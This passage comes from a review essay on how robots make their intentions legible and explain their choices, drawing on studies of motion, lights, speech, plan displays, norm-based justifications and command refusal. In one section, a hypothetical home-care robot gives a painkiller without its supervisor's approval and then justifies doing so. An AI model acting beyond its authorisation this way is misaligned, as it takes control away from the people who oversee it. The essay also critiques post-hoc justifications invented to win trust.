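3. After every action in a plan, the software asks how well the actions so far would suit each candidate goal. It divides the cost of the cheapest plan for that goal by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes those actions. The result, R, is 1 if the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal, and falls as they become more of a detour. It then turns these values into probabilities in proportion to exp(R/τ), where τ sets how strongly the observer reacts to inefficiency.
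4. The software scores each plan by how close the observer comes, on average over its steps, to being certain of the real goal. It subtracts a penalty for the plan's cost and picks the plan with the best score.

In the earlier example, R on the plain path is 8/9 = 0.89 for A and 8/10 = 0.80 for B. On the exaggerated path, it is 8/9.5 = 0.84 for A and 8/12.5 = 0.64 for B. If τ is 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.71 to 0.88. Persiani and Hellström treat R as a measure of predictability, so the same conflict recurs, because the exaggerated path lowers R for A while increasing its lead over B.

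The second step is the most interesting, because people often don't know what information the robot has. Persiani and Hellström imagine a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show, so the commander could mistake a detour around one of them for a trip to another room. The robot therefore uses the commander's empty map to calculate a route's legibility and its own map to calculate the effort required. In the illustration, it crosses some of the obstacles despite the extra effort, because that route stays away from the other rooms.

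This only works if the robot's estimate of the commander's beliefs is right. Persiani and Hellström's robot gets that estimate in advance. Vinanzi describes a robot that tracks a human observer's beliefs during the task, including false ones, and reports that this helped the collaboration.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard sets of planning problems, with four candidate goals each time. The table compares the chosen plan with the cheapest plan for five of the sets, assuming that the observer sees every action. A value of 1.5 means half as much again:

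| Problem set | Legibility, no cost penalty | Length, no cost penalty | Legibility, moderate penalty | Length, moderate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The kitchen and ferry plans became noticeably clearer with a fairly modest increase in length. In the blocks problems, the planner could raise its score by repeating loops of actions, and the plans became six times as long. The grid problems, which involve moving around a floor plan, gained almost nothing, which is discouraging for builders of delivery robots. Persiani and Hellström write that lengthening plans could always make them more legible, but their figures for intrusion detection show no gain when the observer sees everything.

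Persiani and Hellström measured these gains only with a simulated observer that reasons the way their method assumes. They leave it to future work to test whether people judge legibility the same way.

### When a person and a robot share the controls

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot helps move the arm towards the object it predicts they want. This can make everyday tasks possible for people with motor impairments. Because the goal is the person's, they need to see whether the robot has predicted it correctly. If they can't tell, they will keep steering when they could let go, or notice too late that the arm is heading for the wrong object.

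In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm moves in a way that shows which object it guesses the person wants. Many times a second, it scores possible directions for progress and for how much more likely a person would be to push that way if they wanted the guessed object instead of the nearest rival. A setting called λ determines how much the second score counts. The person starts with 60 per cent of the control. As the arm gets close to the object and more than 60 per cent confident of its guess, the person's share can fall to 20 per cent, and if they let go of the stick, the arm finishes the job.

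Twenty people tried this in a simulation by steering a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and asked them whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They rated the robot in separate trials, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Level of legibility | Named the inferred target correctly | Thought the robot understood them | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
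|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 54% | 38% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Medium (λ = 5) | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| High (λ = 10) | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With two targets, 54 per cent is hardly better than chance. The medium setting almost entirely solved that problem, so the high setting had little left to improve. People found the robot more intuitive at the high setting, but they didn't think they collaborated with it any better, and some complained that it was too assertive. A designer who tuned the arm only for correct answers would probably have chosen the high setting and annoyed some users.

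Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart, with λ at either 0 or 1. Legible movement reduced the effort they put into steering by 27 per cent and raised the collaboration rating from 5.28 to 8.17, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. For someone who tires easily, the reduced effort is worth the extra time, although Liu and colleagues don't report whether any participants had a motor impairment.

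The study gives good evidence that people stop steering when they can see that the arm has understood them. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test cases in which the arm was confident but guessed wrong. They acknowledge that legible movement could make such a mistake harder to ignore. The person would see the error sooner, but the arm could have up to 80 per cent of the control by then, so correcting it might take more effort than before. Researchers should test this before using such an arm to feed anyone.

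### Lights, gestures and a voice

A robot that is standing still can't show its plan through motion, so it needs another kind of signal. At a kerb, for example, it might be about to cross, turn or do nothing. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of signals on the same wheeled robot. One used only a strip of coloured lights on the robot's base, while the other used a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which turned its head, gestured and spoke.

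The robot had five messages to convey: that it was idle, wanted attention, was about to turn left, had an error or had met an obstacle. To announce a turn, for example, the light strip showed a sweeping yellow light, like a car's indicator. The humanoid looked and pointed left and said "Turning left." After each message, people chose its meaning from a list. The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors who saw the robot in a museum in Munich. In the museum, an experimenter operated the robot by remote control.

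Across the two settings, these were the shares of people who understood three of the messages:

| Message | Lights only | Head, gestures and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

Red lights worked fairly well for an error, presumably because people know them from cars and appliances. The richer signals did better by a statistically significant margin, although Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are as effective for simple states like this. A better reason to use a red light is that it is cheap and most people understand it. The yellow light did badly even though the researchers had copied a convention from traffic. The list of answers included "announced to turn" without a direction, so 33 per cent may overstate how many people could have got out of the robot's way.

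For the obstacle message, the humanoid pointed at a forklift in its path and asked people to clear it. Speech raised the share of people who chose "error" from 28 to 54 per cent, but 77 per cent chose it when they saw the red light. Schreiter and colleagues count "error" as correct, but a person who hears a robot ask for help could reasonably answer that it "tried to get attention", so the scoring probably makes the spoken version look worse than it was.

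The setting made an even bigger difference than the type of signal. The average share of correct answers was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. The procedure may explain some of the gap, since online participants could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, from different angles. But the visitors also had advantages that a pedestrian doesn't. They stood in a screened-off area, knew that the robot was going to signal something, and heard a sound when each message began and ended. Results from online videos are therefore a poor basis for deciding that a signal is ready for the street.

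### Drawing the plan while it runs

A robot can also show its whole plan on a screen. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested this with R5, a cheap tracked robot that searches a space for people. R5 chooses its actions using six drives, each with a priority and a trigger. Roam keeps the robot moving and steers it round obstacles. If the corner sensors detect something close, Emergency Avoid interrupts and makes the robot reverse and turn. The other drives are Sleep, Protect Motors, Detect Human and Moving So Look, which keeps the sensor head scanning while the robot moves.

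The display, ABOD3, draws these drives as the branches of a tree. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson explain in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017) that an element flashes when the planner calls it, glows according to how often the planner has used it, and slowly dims afterwards. A viewer can see what the robot is doing now and what it was doing a moment ago. The display takes its data from the planner's own reports, so it avoids the problem of the driving models whose text and movements could disagree. For the experiments, the researchers hid the lower branches, left the names of the drives visible, and gave viewers no explanation of the display.

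In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 and a researcher in a pen, and about half also saw the display. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, with the screen either on or off. Participants in both experiments then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who didn't know which group each person belonged to, marked the answers out of 6.

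| Measure | Video, no display | Video, display | Real robot, no display | Real robot, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display was only a few flashing labels, but it nearly doubled people's accuracy in both experiments. Their accounts were still often wrong. One person with a scientific or technical degree thought R5 was mapping the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. In the video, the Sleep label lit up whenever the robot lay motionless with its lights off, but only one person who saw the display worked out that it was sleeping.

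People were poor judges of how well they understood the robot. Those who saw the display with the video gave much more accurate accounts, but they were hardly more likely to say they understood the robot's objective. Among those who saw the real robot with the display, 89 per cent said they understood what R5 was trying to do, but the average score was only 59 per cent of the maximum. This could be a problem outside a science centre, because someone who wrongly believes they understand a robot may stand in its way or rely on it for help.

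The researchers had also expected that people who could see the mechanism would be less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. But in the video experiment, many more of the people who could see it said that the robot was thinking. That result was only just statistically significant, and the difference among those who saw the real robot was too small to count as evidence. Ratings of intelligence didn't change significantly in either experiment. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how hard it is to find one's way around a room, and were surprised by how many steps it took. The labels may also be partly responsible, since flattering names can make even an accurate display misleading. For example, "Detect Human" sounds like an act of recognition, but the drive starts when the robot has moved far enough since it last found someone, is near an obstacle and senses heat.

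### Speaking the plan aloud

A screen isn't practical for every robot, so in *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) made R5 say which behaviours it was selecting as it selected them. In their first experiments, people understood the talking robot significantly better than the silent one, an improvement comparable to that from the display. Speech had no significant effect on how people felt about the robot, though it may have made their feelings slightly more positive.

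A plan is harder to convey in speech than on a screen. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a planner like R5's can call its elements thousands of times a minute. A screen can show many of them at once and let the viewer pick out what matters, but a voice can only say one sentence at a time. The software therefore has to leave out nearly everything, and the listener can't tell what is missing.

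Speech also seems to make people more confident. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that people who watched a video of the talking robot were far more willing to say that they understood it, and he wonders whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Average accuracy did not rise above 59 per cent in any of the thesis's experiments, including those with larger online samples. When Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on the robot, people found it more likeable and intelligent, although it behaved almost identically. They seem to have watched it more closely, which improved their understanding, but the cover also drew their attention away from the display or the speech, which then helped less. A company that gives its robot an appealing appearance may therefore need to make its signals more prominent.

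A robot that talks can choose when to speak. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi recruited 85 people for a study of a robot that folded and moved clothes and sometimes made mistakes. Short explanations given in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* presents an approach that describes the plan during the action, including any replanning and repairs. For a robot in a corridor, a brief explanation when the plan changes may be the best compromise.

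### Which channel suits which place

Legible motion suits people who are already watching the robot closely, such as someone sharing the controls of a robot arm or working across a table from one. It needs no extra equipment, and Liu and colleagues argue that it spares users from dividing their attention between the task and a screen. It works less well on a crowded pavement, because a robot that swings wide to make its goal clear to one pedestrian may block another.

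Passers-by need signals that they can understand the first time. The evidence from Munich supports using red lights for faults and spoken words for turns and requests. A lit arrow might work better than the sweeping yellow light, but Schreiter and colleagues didn't test one. Warehouse staff who see the robot every day could learn what the yellow light means.

No single channel reaches everybody. Girma, who was walking with a guide dog when she met the delivery robot, would have learned nothing from a light or a curve in its path, and a deaf pedestrian would learn nothing from a spoken "Turning left." Speech can also be a nuisance in a hospital ward at night. In *Sounding Robots*, Orthmann, Leite and colleagues propose non-verbal sounds for robots that only share a space with people, to convey information such as urgency and where the robot intends to go. These sounds are less intrusive than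 speech, though people may have to learn them. A public robot should probably give its most important messages, such as which way it is about to move, in both light and sound.

A live display of the plan is most useful to someone who supervises the robot or has time to watch it, like the visitors in Bristol. The amount of detail should depend on who is looking. Theodorou and colleagues expect developers to want individual actions and sensor readings, while most other users would prefer an overview. They also warn that making a robot's internal data available creates a privacy risk. In a hospital, a screen that listed every delivery could show anyone in the corridor which patient was getting which medicine.

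### The norm behind the detour

Nearly all of these methods show what the robot is trying to reach or what it is about to do. They seldom show the norm that made it choose one way of acting over another. This can mislead people even when the robot is behaving well.

Suppose the robot in the first example is going to A but swings wide to keep a kerb ramp clear. It has travelled 3.5 units so far, with 7 left to A and 6 left to B. By the formula, an observer who doesn't know about the ramp gives A a probability of only 0.27 and concludes that the robot is probably going to B. Now suppose the observer knows the norm of keeping ramps clear, and knows that the shortest route to A that respects it is 10.5 units long instead of 8. They would then expect a robot going to A to make this detour, and the probability of A rises to 0.82. The detour makes sense only to people who already know the norm and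 can see the ramp, so people can't learn an unfamiliar norm from legible motion.

Lights and displays could show which norm a robot is following, but designers have mostly used them for other things. None of the five messages in the Munich study mentions a norm, even though R5 follows one. Its designers allow it to sleep only near an obstacle, because a robot that shut down in the middle of the floor might trip someone. The display shows "Roam" and then "Sleep", so the people watching can't tell that the robot was keeping out of their way.

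A planner with explicit norms could supply the missing information. The shop robot's planner counts norm violations for every plan it compares, so a pavement robot with a similar planner could check whether the shorter route would have broken its norm about ramps. If so, it could say "Going round to keep the ramp clear" as it turned. With a trained model, the builder would first have to test whether the norm had changed the route.

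## Answering people who ask why

A robot that announces "Going round to keep the ramp clear" has guessed what the people nearby want to know. Often it will guess wrong or say nothing, and someone will have to ask. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, describe a request for an explanation as an attempt to get knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. The robot therefore has to work out what knowledge the questioner is missing. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is a poor answer because the questioner almost certainly knew that already.

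Most "why" questions are contrastive, meaning they have the form "why this and not that?", but people rarely say the second half, which makes the questions harder to answer. An owner who asks the shop robot why it bought the glasses might mean "and not the watch" or "when I would rather have kept the money".

### How the shop robot works out an answer

The shop robot had enough money for one of two items, and its norm against theft outranked its errand of bringing home as many items as possible. It can answer a question about any feature of its trajectory that its logic can express. Arnold and colleagues set out the procedure for questions of the form "why ψ?", where ψ (psi) stands for some fact about what the robot did:

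1. The robot checks whether ψ is true. If it isn't, the robot corrects the questioner.
2. It checks whether any possible trajectory would have made ψ false. If none would, it answers that the alternative was impossible.
3. If there are such trajectories, it finds the one that breaks its norms least, using the same priorities and weights as the planner.
4. It compares that trajectory with the real one and reports whether the alternative would have been worse or just as good.

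*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* gives an example of each outcome:

| Question | What the robot finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | The premise is false | "I bought the glasses." |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | No trajectory does this | "It was impossible for me to buy everything." |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | The best alternative is just as good | It could have avoided this without breaking more important rules |
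| Why did you not leave the store while holding everything? | The best alternative is worse | It could have, but only by breaking more important rules |

In the last example, ψ is `for some x: G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x))` in the robot's logic, meaning there is an item the robot never held outside the shop. The watch is such an item. The robot could also have made ψ false, because nothing physically stops it from walking out with both items.

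The robot could have obtained both items by stealing both, which breaks the theft norm twice, or by buying one and stealing the other, which breaks it once. It therefore uses the second kind of trajectory as its alternative, and happens to choose the version in which it buys the watch and steals the glasses. That alternative involves one theft and no missing items, while the real trajectory involved no theft and one missing item. The alternative is worse because the norm against theft has higher priority.

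The robot gives this answer in stages, so an owner in a hurry can stop after the first reply. It first says that it could have left with everything but that this "would have broken more important rules". If the owner asks how, it lists the actions it would have taken. If the owner asks which rules it would have broken, it says that it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. If the owner asks how that would have been worse, it says that leaving with the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The robot stores the comparison until someone asks a new "why" question, so it can answer follow-ups without planning again.

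Choosing the least bad alternative keeps the comparison fair, because a robot that could pick any alternative could defend almost anything by comparing it with something worse. Companies do this too. Stop & Shop defended Marty by comparing it with sending employees down the aisles every hour, rather than with running Marty when the shop was closed.

The procedure is sensitive to wording, though. An owner could easily mean the same thing by "why didn't you buy everything?" and "why did you not leave the store while holding everything?", but only the second question brings up the norm against theft. The reply to the first is also unhelpful. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't work out why something was impossible, so it can't say that the owner gave it too little money, which is probably what the owner needs to hear.

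*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* also reports a small online study with 89 usable participants. One group read the robot's full dialogues, another read terse replies such as "The alternative was impossible" with no follow-ups, and a third read the full content with the norms left almost as raw formulas. People who read the full dialogues gave higher ratings than either other group for understanding what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also reported more trust that the robot would obey norms than the raw-formula group did. Their trust was higher than the terse-reply group's too, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .060), although the paper counts the hypothesis as confirmed. All of these results are self-ratings, and the visitors who watched R5 showed that people can badly misjudge how well they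 understand a robot.

### Why the answer is faithful

The robot constructs its comparison from the same norms, ranking and model of the shop that it used to choose the action. Although it does this after the event, the comparison is not the kind of story that Arnold and colleagues condemn. If there had been a better way of leaving with everything, the planner would have taken it, so "That would have been worse" describes the condition on which the choice depended. Without the theft norm, the robot would have left with both items.

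Arnold and colleagues describe these answers as accurate but imprecise. The planner never directly compared these two trajectories, since it worked by improving the values of many states at once. A single comparison also leaves out everything else the robot might have done. An owner who thinks the robot has picked the wrong alternative for comparison can ask about a different one, and in principle can keep asking until satisfied.

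The procedure can't yet handle actions with uncertain results, and *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* leaves open how a robot should explain a bad result caused only by bad luck.

False beliefs cause more trouble. Suppose the robot on Forbes Avenue had used this procedure with the faulty map that Starship blamed, and Ackerman had asked why it was standing on the ramp. The robot would have checked the premise against its map, found no ramp there and replied that it wasn't standing on one. Ackerman would have found this answer maddening, even though it accurately reflected the information the planner was using. It would have helped an engineer, though, by pointing to the map as the source of the error.

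The procedure also assumes that the robot acted as well as its norms allowed, so it never checks whether the alternative might have been better. A robot that uses it can't say "I should have stopped further back." Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, argue that robots ought to be good at such admissions. People often hide their mistakes to protect their reputations, but a robot has no reputation to protect and can say plainly that it failed or didn't understand. Scheutz and colleagues expect that some companies will want their robots to protect the company's reputation. They argue that this doesn't reduce the blame people put on the robot, and makes them more likely to wrongly blame other people too.

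### What the questioner didn't know

The shop robot gives everyone the same answer, because it keeps no record of what people know or why they are asking. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose a different approach, called model reconciliation, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their account, a plan puzzles people when their picture of the task differs from the robot's, so the robot should find the difference that matters and correct it.

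Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. When asked to carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem doesn't expect the robot to tuck in its arm. The robot explains this step by saying that moving requires a tucked arm.

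Write C(plan, M) for the cost of a plan according to a model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The plan is puzzling if

`C(robot's plan, person's model) > C*(person's model)`

and the robot has explained it once

`C(robot's plan, corrected model) = C*(corrected model)`

If every action counts equally, the person at first expects a plan with 3 actions, but the robot's plan has 4. After the correction, the shortest plan they can think of also has 4. To find the correction, the software starts from the person's model and searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the two plans equal in length. It can only use changes that bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so it can't invent a fact to make the robot's plan look good.

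The smallest correction can come undone later. The person in this example is wrong about three things: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Suppose the robot mentions only the arm, and the person later reads in the manual that the torso must be down. The robot's plan now looks faulty, because the person sees no action that lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if nothing the person learns later about the robot's model can spoil it:

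| What the robot tells the person | Plan looks best now | Plan still looks best after any later correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Yes | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking it lowers the torso | Yes | Yes |
| All three facts | Yes | Yes |

A bystander who will never see the robot again needs only the first version, but a nurse who works beside it every day would be better off with the second.

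Model reconciliation could supply what the shop robot leaves out. If the owner misremembers how much money they handed over and asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it should answer, "you gave me enough for only one". The original method covers facts and costs but not norms, though a builder could add norms to the things a person may be wrong about. A robot that swings wide to avoid a kerb ramp would then tell an observer who didn't know about the ramp that there is one, and tell an observer who didn't know the norm that it keeps ramps clear. This seems feasible because *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that researchers have extended the approach to Markov decision processes, the kind of model the shop robot's planner uses.

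The main obstacle is that the robot has to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it does, and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes later work by Sreedharan that finds explanations suited to a whole set of possible beliefs. The paper's own method treats the person's question as an extra constraint on the plan, much as the shop robot does, so the robot doesn't have to guess what the person believes. With a stranger on the pavement, the question may be the robot's only clue. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) also cites evidence that people value some corrections more than others, even when the corrections are equivalent in theory.

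Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, tested whether people explain plans in this way. Participants played a robot in a damaged building and justified its route by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve people had no limit on what they could mark, and most of their explanations included every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked only the smallest sufficient set. The task hardly allowed any other kind of explanation, so the results can't show that people would choose this one. Many participants also added written comments, and participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were enough.

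The method also changes only the person's picture, and in Pittsburgh the robot's picture was apparently wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow that a person may dispute the explanation and try to correct the robot instead. Kasenberg and colleagues' dialogue system also lets the owner ask the robot to suppose that it had different norms, and they regard the system as a step towards reconciliation in both directions.

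### Reasons that work and reasons that are true

Correcting a person's facts won't always satisfy them, because they may know all the facts and still think the robot did wrong. When two norms conflict, the robot has to break one, and somebody will probably disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, that compared a robot's plain explanations with justifications that also cite a norm or value. The justifications did more to reduce moral disapproval and restore trust, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done.

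The home-care robot that gave a painkiller without approval could explain its action by saying, "I couldn't reach the supervisor." It could justify the action by adding that relieving severe pain mattered more than waiting for permission, because it had good grounds to think the dose was harmless. A relative who thinks the robot should have waited could still find the justification reassuring. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act while crediting it with general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

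One justification can be evidence of a robot's general competence only if the norm it cites actually guided the planner, and the person who hears it can't tell whether it did. A dispenser that releases a dose whenever it loses its connection for ten minutes could play the same recording about severe pain, and would presumably win back much of the same trust. The more effectively justifications restore trust, the more a company gains by writing them for robots that don't weigh norms at all.

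The experiments are a good reason to build robots that can justify their actions, but not a reason to add the justifications afterwards. A workable rule from the shop robot's approach is to generate the explanation from the comparison that decided the action. If no norm affected the choice, the robot might just say that it took the shortest route.

A justification can do more than soothe people if it helps them predict what the robot will do next. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested this with a system that checks plans against three ethical principles. They used the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one.

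| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pulling the lever | Not pulling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | It contains no action marked as bad in itself | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better than the one it leads to | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | It causes nothing bad | Impermissible | Permissible |

For the utilitarian check, the system adds up the value of each outcome, counting each death as −1 and each life saved as +1. Pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4, and not pulling it scores 1 − 5 = −4.

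The system can also answer contrastive questions. Suppose it has recommended leaving the lever alone under the do-no-harm principle, and someone asks why it didn't recommend pulling it. The system looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the principle. There isn't one, so it drops the principle, plans again and checks what is wrong with the new plan. It then answers that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of the one person, while the man's action wouldn't cause the deaths of the five.

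Krarup and colleagues analysed answers from 245 people, who each read one verdict about the lever and the reason for it. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. The utilitarian and deontological groups had both read that pulling the lever was permissible, but the utilitarian group thought it much more likely that the robot would approve of the push. Since the verdict was the same, the difference must have come mainly from the reason. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than ratings of trust, because people had to apply what they had learned.

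Some groups also read a contrastive version, which added a verdict on the other option. It seemed to help a little, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may supply the contrast themselves. If so, a robot with only a few seconds can leave the contrast out.

One pair of famous dilemmas is a narrow test. The deontological explanation, that pulling a lever isn't bad in itself, also leaves out the designer's list of which actions are bad. Whether the robot would object to pushing someone depends on whether pushing is on that list, and participants had to assume that the list was like their own.

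The system also shows how easily software could justify a plan with reasons the planner didn't use. In the paper's example, the questioner is still dissatisfied and asks again, this time choosing utilitarianism. The system then generates the explanation that pulling the lever is permissible because it saves more lives. People can usefully explore a decision this way, as long as the robot also reports which principle it planned under. But a company could use the same software to search for a principle that permits a plan the robot made on other grounds.

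People have some defence against this, because they notice when a reason doesn't suit the speaker. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 people a picture of a person or a small humanoid robot offering them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The speaker always explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the plausibility of the speaker having eaten cookies with friends at 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. Those who found the reason less plausible also trusted the speaker less, suspected worse intentions and were less likely to take the cookie.

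Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but didn't vary it directly, so it is uncertain whether implausible reasons lower trust. People who already distrust robots may find whatever a robot says implausible. If implausible reasons do lower trust, that effect protects people only from clumsy falsehoods. A patrol robot that says it is keeping the park safe sounds plausible even if its planner is doing something else.

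A true explanation can also sound implausible. The shop robot had no reason for buying the glasses instead of the watch, but an owner told this might suspect a deal with the glasses maker. A designer who cared only about trust would have the robot invent a preference. It would be better to let the owner ask what else the robot could have done, and learn that buying the watch would have left the errand just as incomplete.

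### Refusing a command

A robot also has to give reasons when it refuses a command. Scheutz and colleagues want a robot to check whether the person is authorised to give the command, whether it can carry out the command and whether it should. If it refuses, it should say which check failed. Sometimes several fail, and the robot has to choose what to mention.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied commands that were both wrong and difficult. In their videos, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman called Gabbie. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot refuses in one of four ways, and 97 people each chose the refusal they preferred for three of the commands. Their 291 choices were:

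| What the refusal mentioned | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| That it would be wrong and that the robot would probably or possibly fail | 126 | 43% |
| Only that the robot would probably or possibly fail | 13 | 4% |
| Neither ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 7% |

Nearly nine in ten choices included the norm. How harmful the command was and how likely the robot was to fail made almost no difference. People who wanted only the norm thought the robot's throwing ability was irrelevant. Those who wanted both reasons often said users should know what the robot can't do, and some hoped this would discourage people from asking again.

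The even split over mentioning ability may not hold elsewhere. Hanson and colleagues had told the participants beforehand what was difficult for the robot, so they didn't need the information. The participants also watched videos with no time pressure, and they generally thought even the command with the empty cup was wrong. A bystander who knows nothing about the robot might care more about its limits.

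If either reason alone would have stopped the robot, an explanation that gives only one is true but can mislead. Mentioning only the norm may give the impression that the robot throws well, while mentioning only its weak arm suggests that it would have thrown the coffee if its arm were stronger.

The shop robot's procedure would give the answer that people liked least. It first checks whether an alternative was possible, and checks the norms only if it was. If asked why it didn't throw coffee at Gabbie, a robot that can't throw would say only that this was impossible. A builder could fix this by having the robot check the action against its list of norms even when the action is impossible. The robot could then say that it wouldn't throw the coffee even if it could, which would be a faithful answer because its planner obeys the norms on that list.

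### When to speak

The shop robot speaks only when someone asks. Arnold and colleagues would like a robot to answer some questions before people ask them, but a robot that explains everything soon becomes a nuisance. The obvious rule is to explain whatever surprises people. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tests this rule in an online survey.

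Thirty-three people from academic institutions read short descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In the paper's introductory example, a user asks the robot to clear the cups from a table, but it first opens the dishwasher, which is farther away. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

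Wang and colleagues' fitted model predicts that about 42 per cent of people who weren't surprised at all would still want an explanation, as would about 89 per cent of those in the middle of the surprise scale. Surprise is therefore a useful signal, but a robot that stayed silent after unsurprising actions would still disappoint many people. The evidence is also limited. The analysis doesn't seem to allow for each person having given several responses, so it probably understates the uncertainty. Participants also didn't see a robot move or have to listen to it while cooking.

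Participants also rated how useful six kinds of explanation were, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Only its overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action itself | 1.53 |

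In the dishwasher example, "the dishwasher is closed, so I'm opening it before I pick up the cups" would therefore be a much better answer than "I'm clearing the table". The low score for the overall goal supports Fox, Long and Magazzeni's warning about stating the obvious. The survey didn't include a reason that cited a norm, so a builder can't learn from it whether people in a kitchen want to hear one.

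Wang and colleagues turned these results into a method for robots that choose ready-made plans according to their beliefs and goals. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that a particular person would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list so it doesn't explain the same step twice. The explanation includes the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and any larger plan containing it. The robot then adds the steps up to the one that changes one of those conditions, such as opening the closed dishwasher door. Like the shop robot's answers, the content is faithful because it comes from the conditions the robot used to select the plan.

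The rule for when to speak is cruder. It is based only on pairs of actions, so a robot that had once explained why it stopped after reaching a kerb would say nothing the next time, even if it then stopped on a ramp. The rule also treats every explanation as heard and accepted. With a stranger, the robot has no history. If it starts with an empty list, it will explain everything to every passer-by. It could start instead with a list of what most people expect, but then it won't explain other actions that surprise this particular person.

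Other research suggests that timing matters. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted explanations more after errors and unexpected behaviour than after routine success. They also cite a study of a simulated search and rescue task that compared robots that always explained themselves, did so only on request, or never did. It found that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. Short answers that people can follow up on, like the shop robot's, suit such tasks because the listener decides how much time to spend.

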